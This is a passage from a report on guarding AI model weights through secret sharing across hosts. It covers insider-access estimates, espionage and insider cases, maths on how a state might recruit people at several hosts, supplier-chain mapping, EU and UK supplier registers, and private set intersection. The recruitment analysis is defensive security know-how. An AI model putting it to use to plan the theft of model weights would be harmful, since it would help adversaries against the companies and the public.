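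Feldman's version would be a bad choice for weights, because anyone can calculate 64<sup>0</sup>, 64<sup>1</sup> and so on until they get 339, which reveals the 42. Larger numbers wouldn't help, since a 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values. Torben Pedersen's 1991 version prevents this by mixing a second random number into each fingerprint. It would catch a splitting program that sent a host a damaged share, but it wouldn't detect a dealer that kept a copy of everything.

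Cryptographic keys don't have this problem because a key can be just a random number. Three hosts can each draw a number, say 17, 80 and 45, and treat the sum modulo 100 as the key. The key is 42, but nobody adds the numbers up. The hosts can't create a language model this way, because almost no set of random numbers is a useful model. The weights come from a long calculation on training data, and someone will have seen them whole unless the hosts did the entire calculation under MPC.

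MPC training works for small networks. Keller and Sun (2022), in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours, which an ordinary graphics card can do in minutes. Training a language model this way would be impractical. LLaMA-7B learned from a trillion tokens, and even if an MPC system could process 100 training tokens a second, much faster than the inference speeds above, the run would take 317 years. A thousand sets of servers in parallel might finish in four months, but frontier models are far larger than LLaMA-7B. Researchers training a model under MPC also couldn't inspect the weights when something went wrong.

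### How many employees can reach the weights

The most specific public estimate of how many people can access model weights is more than two years old. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, quote Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, as saying that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. In Thiergart (2025), *Security*, the co-leader of an industry task force said in a talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Even RAND's second-lowest security level, which doesn't aim to stop insiders, rules that out.

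Nevo argued that no chief executive could be 98% sure of each of 50 employees. Even with that much confidence, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. The result depends heavily on the 2% chance that each person is dishonest, which is an illustration and seems high for carefully chosen staff. With 300 people and a 0.1% chance each, the chance of a leak is 26%, still far too high for something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

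For the security level meant to stop insiders, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, at most 50 work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Reducing access is difficult partly because popular software for debugging and for studying how models work needs full access.

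Restricting the output can partly reconcile these views, but only if the limit is strict. RAND gives the example of one gigabyte per researcher per month, for up to 50 accounts. At that rate, one person would need 2,000 months to remove a 2-terabyte model. But RAND warns that 4 bits per weight may be enough for good performance, and that a quarter of the weights might give dangerous capabilities. Together these reduce the target to 125 gigabytes, which someone controlling all 50 accounts could take in two and a half months. Another of RAND's examples, a total output of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, would be much safer.

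Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from 2025, lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. The company's February 2026 risk report still describes this rule, which requires a second employee to approve each request. As at the NSA, this should raise the minimum insider set from one to two. However, Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections stop the employees best placed to steal a model, "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

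A case from April 2026 shows why the type of access matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key for Anthropic's models, then used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The key let them send questions to the model, but no one took any weights.

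### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an employee of a leading AI company involved designs and documents. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

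The material, which included chip designs, covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge let the trade-secret verdict stand.

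On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

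Secret sharing would have made no difference to Ding. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Ding's 2,000 pages were also much smaller than a model, and so easier to move unnoticed.

### Whether the owner's access makes sharing pointless

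Secret sharing is meant to protect the weights from the hosts, so it can still be useful even if hundreds of the owner's employees can copy the weights. Those employees could leak the model before the company hired any host, and they still could if it used only its own data centres.

Whether splitting the weights is worth the cost depends on how the owner's risk of leaking them compares with the hosts' risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year the owner's side has a 1% chance of leaking the weights and a host with a complete copy has a 2% chance. The combined risk is about 3%. Splitting the weights between three independent hosts, all of which are needed, reduces it to just over 1%. If the owner's own risk is 10%, the same change only lowers the total from 11.8% to 10%, and the owner would probably do better to spend the money on restricting its staff. Splitting the weights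 can't reduce the total below the owner's own risk, just as it can't remove the risk from the insider who reached every host in the earlier example.

The known leaks of model weights suggest that recipients deserve attention. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online after Meta began giving researchers access, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed a customer's employee. In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through people outside the company that trained them.

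AI companies don't always make clear whether they promise to protect their weights from their hosts' employees. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when Anthropic's security policy excluded some insiders from the threats it covered, it meant Anthropic's own staff, not employees of Amazon or Google. On that reading, Anthropic still promised to protect its weights from the cloud companies' employees. Secret sharing would be one way to do that.

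Secret sharing doesn't protect a model from hosts that already have the whole model. Anthropic's report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If full copies run on those companies' machines, splitting another copy among the three adds no protection from them. Sharing would be more useful for a backup held by other hosts, or for a model the owner hasn't yet released.

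## How a state can recruit its way to several shares

Rogue employees can usually steal only what their jobs let them reach, but an intelligence service can choose whom to recruit and spend years searching.

| Route | People needed for three shares | Main difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit someone who already reaches all three hosts | One | Finding that person, who may not exist |
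| Recruit one person at each host | Three | Any of them may report the approach |
| Place an agent in a contractor that serves all three | One | Getting the agent hired and assigned to the right machines |

### Why a state would prefer a single recruit

Every approach is a risk for the recruiter, because the target may tell an employer or the police. If each target does so with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *m* approaches is exposed is

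$$1-(1-d)^m.$$

With *d* = 0.2, this is 20% for one approach, 36% for two and about 49% for three. The 0.2 is illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* for data-centre staff.

These figures overstate the state's chances, because getting three recruits will probably take more than three approaches. Suppose 5% of targets accept, 20% report the approach, and the rest refuse but keep quiet. If the service keeps approaching new people at one host until somebody accepts or reports it, the chance that someone accepts first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. If one report ends the whole operation, the chance of getting a recruit at all three hosts is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A single approach to someone with access to all three hosts has a 5% chance of success, which is about six times as high.

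Separate recruits also have to stay in place until the last one is ready, because shares from different refresh periods can't be combined. If a state needs three recruits and takes a year to recruit each one in turn, the first has to wait two years and the second has to wait one. If each waiting recruit has a 10% chance of being discovered per year, the chance that both are still in place when the third is ready is 0.9³, or about 73%.

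### Xu Yanjun's search across the aviation industry

Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), whose job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Davis's (2024) appeals court opinion in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* describes how Xu and his colleagues invited experts from foreign companies to give talks in China between 2013 and 2018. Xu used the name Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. He paid the guests a fee and their travel costs, and Chinese engineers met him before each visit to learn what he wanted to know.

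Xu's targets included employees of Honeywell, Boeing, the French engine maker Safran and the aircraft-parts company Stork Fokker. Another target was an engineer who had worked for several aviation companies. The court doesn't suggest that Xu chose her because of that history, but an intelligence service looking for shares would have good reason to prefer someone with a career like hers.

In March 2017 one of Xu's associates used LinkedIn to invite David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, to speak at a university in Nanjing. Zheng warned that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but before the trip he downloaded five of the company's training documents without permission. He received $3,500. He didn't tell GE about the invitation, but the FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed him that November. Zheng agreed to cooperate. Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him in April 2018,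 and Belgian police arrested Xu there.

Xu's failure with Zheng also put his other operations at risk. He and a colleague were carrying four phones. Someone wiped one remotely, but the others contained messages about Xu's attempts to get secrets from other companies. A service that recruits one person at each of three hosts could similarly lose all three recruits through one mistake. *d* also has to cover discovery by investigators, since Zheng himself reported nothing.

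Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago, helped Xu find candidates. Xu gave him the names of at least nine people to try to recruit, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Ji sent back background reports on eight people, seven of whom worked for US defence contractors, according to Radio Free Asia's *US sentences Army Reservist to 8 years in prison for spying*. Much of that work would be easier with data-centre staff, who often list their employers and certifications online. ProPublica's reporters found Microsoft's digital escorts through LinkedIn, and an intelligence service could search the site for technicians who have worked at two hosts.

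Some of Xu's methods did not require the target to cooperate. While his guests were at dinner, MSS officers hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms. He also recruited insiders at a French engine maker's plant in China and had one of them put malware on the computer of a French colleague who often visited, in order to get into the company's network in France. A recruit with no useful access of their own could similarly infect the laptop that a vendor's engineer takes to several hosts.

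Xu's task was easier than collecting shares, because a document from any one of these companies was useful by itself. He received a 20-year sentence but did not serve most of it. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that President Biden granted clemency to Xu and Ji to secure the release of Americans held in China. An officer who expects his government to bring him home has less reason to fear prison than the people he recruits.

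### How one recruit led to another at Twitter

Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees, and the approaches were apparently connected. In December 2014 a Saudi official met Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, and gave him a luxury watch. According to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, Abouammo then repeatedly looked up private information about several accounts, including one belonging to a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family. The official later sent two payments of $100,000 to an account in Lebanon.

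In *Al Sadhan v. Twitter* (2024), a lawsuit over the leaked data, the plaintiffs allege that Abouammo introduced an intermediary to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, in about February 2015, and that the two men together accessed the profiles of more than 6,000 users. Abouammo left Twitter that May but allegedly kept contacting the company with requests on behalf of the Saudi government. Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia.

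A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing hearing (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024)). The Supreme Court then ruled that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice, in the wrong place (Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026)).

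An introduction from a colleague makes the next approach safer, so the exposure formula can overstate the risk to the state. Suppose the first target reports with probability 0.2, but the next two, whom a friend has recommended, do so with probability 0.05. The chance of exposure is then

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.278,$$

or about 28% instead of 49%. Technicians who have worked together at one host and then moved to others could form exactly this kind of chain.

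A shared cover story has a similar effect. If the story is equally likely to be so convincing that nobody reports it or so clumsy that 40% of targets do, the average *d* is still 0.2. But the chance of exposure over three approaches falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 39%, because the approaches tend to succeed or fail together. The same kind of dependence can also help the hosts. If a warning to all their staff raises *d* to 0.4, three approaches have a 78% chance of exposure. But a report to one host may do little to protect the others unless it reaches someone who knows that all three hold shares of the same model.

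A state could easily afford several recruits. Abouammo's watch and cash were worth $242,000, the amount the judge ordered him to forfeit. Three recruits at that price would cost about $726,000, less than 1% of GPT-4's reported training cost.

### North Korean IT workers

North Korea gets its own people hired, so it avoids the risk that a recruit will report it. A worker applies for a remote job under an American's stolen or borrowed identity. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it running alongside other companies' machines in a "laptop farm". The worker logs in from abroad and appears to be in the United States.

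In April 2026, US judges sentenced two Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, for running such farms. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the workers used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The workers earned over $5 million. The companies spent at least $3 million on lawyers and cleaning up their computers, according to Fortune (2026). In a separate case, a Ukrainian man sold identities to workers who got jobs at 40 companies (Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*).

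Some of these workers came through contractors. CyberScoop reports that a man named Prince supplied IT workers to US companies through his firm, Taggcar, from June 2020 to August 2024. He and his alleged co-conspirators placed North Koreans at 64 companies, which paid nearly $950,000 in salaries in total. That averages about $15,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short. A host that hires through an agency like Taggcar relies on the agency to check who the worker is.

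These totals describe whole networks of workers and don't show that one person had access to many companies at once. Some evidence suggests that individuals try to get such access. Google's threat-intelligence researchers reported in 2025 that one North Korean worker was using at least 12 false identities to look for work in Europe and the United States.

For secret sharing, it makes little difference whether one worker holds three jobs or three workers hold one each. Either way, the shares go to the same government, which counts as one adversary under the non-collusion assumption. The minimum insider set would be three in the second case, but that shouldn't reassure the owner, because the state doesn't have to persuade three strangers to commit a crime. The exposure formula still applies, but *d* becomes the chance that an employer detects a false identity, and the same network can supply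 a new identity after each failure.

North Korea has used the scheme mainly to earn money, but US prosecutors have also accused a worker in the Wang network of taking export-controlled files from a California company that develops AI-powered military equipment. Remote workers can't physically open a server, but a developer or system administrator doesn't need to do that to copy a share. AI companies get the same kind of applicant. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to do so.

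### The bribed contractors at Coinbase

Criminals without a state's resources have bought access through a contractor. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that thieves had paid customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customers' records. The breach affected nearly 70,000 people. The thieves demanded $20 million to keep quiet, and Coinbase refused. The company estimated that the breach would cost $180 million to $400 million.

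Reuters traced part of the breach to TaskUs, an outsourcing company, where an employee in India had photographed her work screen with her phone. Customers who sued TaskUs allege that the thieves paid about $200 per photograph. If that is right, a few weeks' wages could be enough to bribe a support worker.

The case is better evidence of how easy it is to find willing contractors than of what a share would cost. Support workers open customers' records all day, so their thefts looked like normal work. A technician would have to do something unusual to copy a share, so would probably want more money. But outsourcing companies work for many clients, and thieves who have recruited one employee can ask which other clients' systems that person can reach.

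### What studies of known spies can show

Most research on spies covers people who betrayed governments. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a 2008 study for the US Defense Department, examined 173 Americans who had spied or tried to since 1947. Of those who began after 1990, two-thirds had volunteered and about 80% had received no payment. Divided loyalties had become more common as a motive and money less common.

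If technicians behave similarly, the exposure formula misses an important case, in which a volunteer approaches the state. The state then risks little beyond falling for a police trap, but it can't choose where its volunteers work. A volunteer at one host would bring one share, and the state would have to recruit the rest. A volunteer at a maintenance firm with keys to three hosts could bring all three shares, so shared contractors matter even if the state never goes looking for one.

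The share of known spies who were contractors would be hard to interpret without knowing what share of the people with access were contractors. If contractors were 30% of the spies and 30% of the people with access, they would be no more likely than anyone else to steal.

The time to discovery varied widely in the cases above. The FBI interviewed Zheng about six months after his trip, whereas Abouammo was first interviewed nearly four years after he received the watch. The TSMC leak went on for almost two years before the company noticed, and Harold Martin's thefts went undetected for nearly 20 years.

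Averages from such cases are misleading because they leave out everyone who is still undetected. Suppose 100 spies start on the same day and each has a 10% chance of discovery per year. After five years, investigators have caught about 41, who lasted 2.8 years on average, counting the year of discovery as a full year. The other 59 are still at work. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that discovery takes less than three years, when the true average is ten.

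### Warnings about AI companies

US officials and AI companies have become much more worried about recruitment. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a woman who approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She claimed to be from a town near where he grew up and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year.

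Few approaches are direct requests for secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that they may start at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. In October federal authorities charged an OpenAI employee over a hidden audio recorder (Justice Department, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not accused him of working for a foreign government.

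DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In a June memorandum, the president had directed agencies to offer AI companies help protecting their technology, including personnel vetting.

The best official numbers come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at US defence contractors. IANS reports that the agency identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from just over 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, so identified attempts per 100 reports rose from about 8 to 13. People may have become better at recognising real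 approaches, or investigators may have changed how they count them. These numbers can't be used to calculate *d* because nobody knows how many approaches went unreported.

Most of this attention goes to researchers and executives at AI companies. A night technician at a hosting company is unlikely to get a briefing from Anthropic's counterintelligence staff, and may not know that the server holds anything a foreign government would want. This gives some protection, because a technician who doesn't know about the share can't offer to sell it, but it also makes them less likely to be suspicious when someone asks a strange question about the server.

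### Why a state might not bother

None of the recruits above stole model weights, and stealing several shares is harder than anything they did. Zheng's documents fitted on a personal computer, and the recruits at Coinbase and TSMC needed only a phone camera. An 8-terabyte share takes about 11 hours to copy, and a technician who can only swap parts may have no way to start the copy.

Logs protect a share less than its size does. Abouammo and Alzabarah had permission to use the system they searched, so someone at Twitter had to notice that their searches had nothing to do with their jobs. A host has an easier task if nobody ever has a legitimate reason to copy a whole share, because it can then raise an alarm whenever someone does.

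A state can also get much of what it wants without recruiting anyone. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about Chinese "distillation" of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The copy is usually less capable than the original, but the developer needs only access to the service.

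A state that insists on the actual weights may find it easier to recruit one of the model owner's employees, who could have access to the complete model. If the owner requires a second employee to approve access, the state would probably need to recruit two. Recruiting someone at each of three independent hosts would then be harder than recruiting at the owner, but recruiting a single technician who can reach all three hosts would be easier.

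## Mapping subcontractors and staffing chains

A technician with access to several hosts may work for a company that the owner of the weights has never dealt with. To find such people before a recruiter does, the owner has to trace which companies work for each host and which subcontractors those companies use.

In risk management, a third party is a company that an organisation buys from directly. A fourth party supplies that company and has no contract with the organisation. In the invented example, Birch is a third party to the owner, and Northgate, the landlord of Birch's building, is a fourth party. If Northgate hires guards through an agency, the agency is a fifth party. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, has rules for critical suppliers that use a single term, "key nth-party provider", for any company in the supplier's chain that is essential to the service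 (PRA, 2024).

### Why a customer rarely sees fourth parties

Without a contract with Northgate, the owner can't demand its staff list or inspect its guardroom. It has to ask Birch, which may not be allowed to answer. Leases are often confidential, as Amazon's generally are with its 180 or more colocation partners, and a supplier may have promised one customer not to mention its work for another.

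Audit reports fill only part of this gap. Many hosts give their customers a SOC 2 report, for which an outside accounting firm examines controls such as door locks, user accounts and backups. When a host relies on another company for some of these controls, the host's management can either include them in the report, in which case the auditor tests them too (the inclusive method), or leave them out (the carve-out method), according to a comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). The audit firm Schellman explains that a company would use a carve-out if it can't be sure of the supplier's full cooperation. A landlord with thousands of tenants has little reason to take part in every tenant's audit.

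Flexential, a US hosting company, reported that it used Equinix's colocation buildings for its European cloud servers in the year to October 2023. Under the carve-out method, an auditor would check how Flexential approves accounts on those servers but not who at Equinix holds the emergency key to the cage, which the auditor would also check under the inclusive method.

A customer can make up for a carve-out by getting the supplier's own report. Colocation operators commission such reports, and Digital Realty has one that covers its data-centre services for all of 2023. But an operator's report can also carve out its guard company or repair contractor, so the customer may need another report for each company in the chain. These audits also don't compare one host with another, so two hosts could both pass even if the same technician holds a badge for each.

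### A procedure for drawing the map

The owner can draw a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, that combines what it learns from contracts, audits and questions to the hosts.

1. For each host, list the sites where the share and its backups may be, the building operators, the maintenance firms, the staffing agencies and the roles that can reach the share.
2. Make each of these a point. Draw an arrow from one point to another if the first has access to the second or decides who gets access, and label the arrow with the kind of access.
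3. Group companies that have the same owner, but keep their separate names.
4. From each point and each group, follow the arrows and count the hosts they lead to. Flag anything that reaches *k* hosts.
5. For each flagged company, find out which roles and people are behind the arrows, and whether any of them can really obtain *k* shares.
6. Repeat the search whenever a contract changes, and at regular intervals in case nobody reported a change.

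In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the search flags the maintenance firm Fenwick because it serves the first and third hosts. It doesn't flag Ortolan, which serves only the second. If Fenwick's parent company bought Ortolan, the group would reach all three hosts. That alone wouldn't add a mark to the owner's table of insiders, because the two firms might keep separate staff and systems, but the owner should ask whether they do. With a threshold of three, companies that reach two hosts are also worth checking, since their staff can lower the minimum insider set.

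Gaps in the owner's records hide a larger share of overlaps than of individual links. Suppose the records contain each real link with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. An overlap between two hosts appears on the map only if both links are recorded, which happens 64% of the time. If the shared company is a fourth party to the owner, the overlap depends on four links, two for each host, and the chance of seeing it falls to 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, so a map that is 80% complete would miss more than half of these overlaps.

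### Three clouds' published lists

EU data-protection law requires a company that processes personal data for its customers to tell them which other companies it uses for that work. The large cloud providers publish lists of these "subprocessors", so part of the procedure can be tried on real data.

OpenAI (2026) lists six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cerebras. An owner in a similar position might choose Google, Microsoft and AWS as its three hosts. The lists below are Google's as it stood in late August 2026, AWS's dated 28 July 2026, and Microsoft's dated 28 February 2025. Microsoft's list may have changed since then.

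Google Cloud lists 37 outside companies, or 30 after grouping those with the same parent. Microsoft (2025) lists 46, of which 34 supply contract staff. AWS lists 16, mostly for text messaging and maps, and none is on the other two lists. Six companies are on both Google's and Microsoft's lists. Grouping by owner adds a seventh, because IBM is on Google's list and its subsidiary Red Hat is on Microsoft's.

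| Company | Listed work for Google | Listed work for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Technical support | Contract staff; installing and operating hardware and software for one SAP service |
| HCL America | Support for Transfer Appliance, a device for moving data to the cloud | Contract staff |
| Infosys | Technical support | Contract staff |
| NetApp | Support for the storage service NetApp Volumes | Running the storage service Azure NetApp Files |
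| Tata Consultancy Services | Technical support | Contract staff |
| TELUS International AI | Transcribing audio | Contract staff |
| IBM | Technical support | Running Azure Red Hat OpenShift, through Red Hat |

An eighth match is uncertain. Google gives an address in Irving, Texas, for Eviden USA, one of six companies on its list that belong to a French state holding company. Microsoft gives the same address for a US company belonging to Atos. The two entries could refer to one company that changed owners in the 18 months between the lists, or to two companies that shared an office.

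Even a definite match can be hard for a computer to find. Both clouds list the same Las Vegas address for TELUS International AI, but Google lists its parent as TELUS and Microsoft lists Lionbridge. The registration numbers can't be matched directly either, because Microsoft uses those issued by the credit-data company Dun & Bradstreet, while Google uses company or tax numbers.

### What the overlap means for a share

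Most of the listed work seems unlikely to give anyone access to a share. Technical support at Google begins when a customer asks for help, and transcribing audio doesn't involve servers that hold weights. Accenture's hardware work for Microsoft comes closest to involving such servers, but it concerns a single SAP service.

If the owner stored one share on NetApp Volumes at Google and another on Azure NetApp Files, NetApp's staff would work on the storage behind both. The owner could avoid this by using ordinary storage at either cloud, so the overlap depends on which services the owner buys as well as which hosts it chooses.

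Two clouds can use the same contractor without sharing any of its staff. Accenture employs more than 700,000 people. If it assigned 500 of them to each cloud at random, fewer than one person on average would work for both. Real assignments aren't random, since both clouds need similar skills, but a company this large can easily keep two teams apart, while the vendor described earlier, with eight engineers in one city, could not. Small local firms are probably the greater danger to secret sharing, and they are much less likely to appear on a public list.

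The absence of an overlap between subprocessor lists is also weak evidence. AWS rents space from many landlords but lists only Amazon companies under infrastructure, because a landlord that doesn't process personal data need not be listed. One of those landlords is the Japanese group NTT, whose subsidiary NTT DATA provides technical support for Google's cloud. The lists alone would not reveal that NTT has links to two of the three hosts. The employees involved are probably different, since one NTT business rents out buildings and the other answers support requests.

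Some companies disclose a little more. Nscale, a GPU cloud, states in *Sub-processors* (2026) that data-centre providers may have controlled physical access to its equipment but have no routine logical access to customers' personal data. An owner of model weights would want to know what logical access counts as routine.

Microsoft's list includes Insight Global, which supplied some of its digital escorts, even though the security plan of the same date didn't mention that a staffing company might employ them. But the list describes the staffing firms' work only as helping to operate, deliver and maintain Microsoft's online services. Microsoft (2026) publishes a separate list for commercial support, so the full overlap with Google could be larger.

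### The EU's registers of suppliers

Financial regulators have built something close to the owner's map, on a much larger scale. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their IT service contracts. For services that support important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors those services depend on. It gives direct suppliers rank 1, their subcontractors rank 2, and so on. Firms identify most suppliers by a standard code, which avoids the matching problems in the clouds' lists.

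DORA also requires a contract for an important service to state whether the supplier may subcontract it and on what conditions. Under more detailed rules from 2025, the supplier must announce significant changes to its subcontracting in advance, and the financial firm can object and end the contract if the supplier goes ahead anyway. The supervisors' draft would also have made financial firms monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission had that article removed because it went beyond what DORA authorised. An owner of weights could write both the right to object and the monitoring duty into its own contracts.

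The EU's three financial supervisors collect banks' supplier registers, so they can see how many banks use the same supplier, which no single bank can tell from its own register. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the supervisors combined the registers with an assessment of how important each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, which puts them under direct EU oversight.

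The 19 providers in ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) include two colocation operators, Equinix and Digital Realty's subsidiary InterXion. The IT-services firms on the list include Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services. Accenture, IBM and Tata are also among the seven companies on both Google's and Microsoft's lists.

Equinix's *Inside the Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company was designated because its financial customers had identified it as supporting critical or important functions. Those customers deal with Equinix directly, so its presence on the list doesn't show that the registers can be used to find a landlord that houses another company's cloud.

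The announcement of the 19 names gives no figures for how many financial firms depend on each supplier, so it doesn't show how concentrated the market is. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that the regulators' first annual report later attributed a third of IT failures to third parties. That figure doesn't show concentration either, because it could come from many small suppliers with one customer each or from a few suppliers that everyone shares.

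### The UK's shorter list

The UK started later and has designated fewer companies. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that five additions on 17 November brought the total to nine.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies designated | 19 in the first round | 9 by November 2026 |
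| Colocation operators | Equinix, InterXion | None |
| IT-services firms | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata | None |
| Also designated by the other | 5 | 5 |

The five companies in common are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg, though Oracle appears through different subsidiaries. UK oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, and the government expects the list to stay short. UK rules also place more requirements on the suppliers themselves. The Bank of England's supervisory statement (2024) requires them to manage risks in their supply chains and map their services. A supplier is better placed than a bank to know who works for it, so this approach should reach further down the chain, but only for nine companies.

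Both regimes are mainly about outages, so they are designed to identify companies whose failure would hurt many customers, while an owner of weights needs to find companies whose staff could read several shares. Bloomberg's data service may be essential to banks without giving its employees any access to a host's servers, and a small repair firm with badges for three hosts would never qualify as critical to the financial system. DORA's registers also cover only IT services. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains the guidelines that the European Banking Authority issued for other suppliers in September 2026. An owner should ask for both kinds of supplier in one register, since guards and cooling engineers can matter as much as software firms.

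No supervisor collects supplier registers from companies that host shares of AI model weights. The model's owner could hire an auditor to collect them, with every host using the same form and company codes. The auditor could then tell the owner which shares have a supplier in common without giving any host's full list to the other hosts.

### Old data and the danger of a complete map

Supplier lists go out of date quickly. Seven of the 16 outside companies on AWS's list joined between 2023 and 2025, according to its change log. AWS promises to update the list at least 30 days before it engages a new supplier. Microsoft has cut its notice for suppliers that support AI functions to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*. A month is plenty of time to move an 8-terabyte share if somebody compares the new name with the other hosts' suppliers.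 But a contractor can assign a different technician at any time without the list changing.

A map that named people would show a thief whom to approach. The owner could reduce this danger by replacing names with code numbers and letting each host keep the key to its own numbers. Someone who stole the map would then learn that an overlap existed, but would need a host's records to find the person. The owner would also have to make sure each person had the same code at every host, or the map would not show the overlap.

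### Comparing staff lists privately

Hosts could look for shared staff using private set intersection, a technique that reveals which entries two lists have in common and hides the rest.

Exchanging hashes (scrambled versions) of names and birth dates would not be safe, because a host could hash the details of everyone likely to work in the city's data centres and look for matches. One common method adds a secret that each host keeps to itself. Both hosts use the same public rule to turn each person's name and birth date into a number. Each host raises its numbers to its own secret power and sends the results to the other, which raises them to its secret power. The order of the two powers makes no difference, so a person on both lists produces the same final number.

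Suppose the rule turns R. Moss into 339, the first host's secret power is 5 and the second's is 7. In arithmetic modulo 607, as in the earlier example of share-checking, the first host's entry for Moss becomes

$$339^5 = 498, \qquad 498^7 = 193,$$

and the second host's becomes

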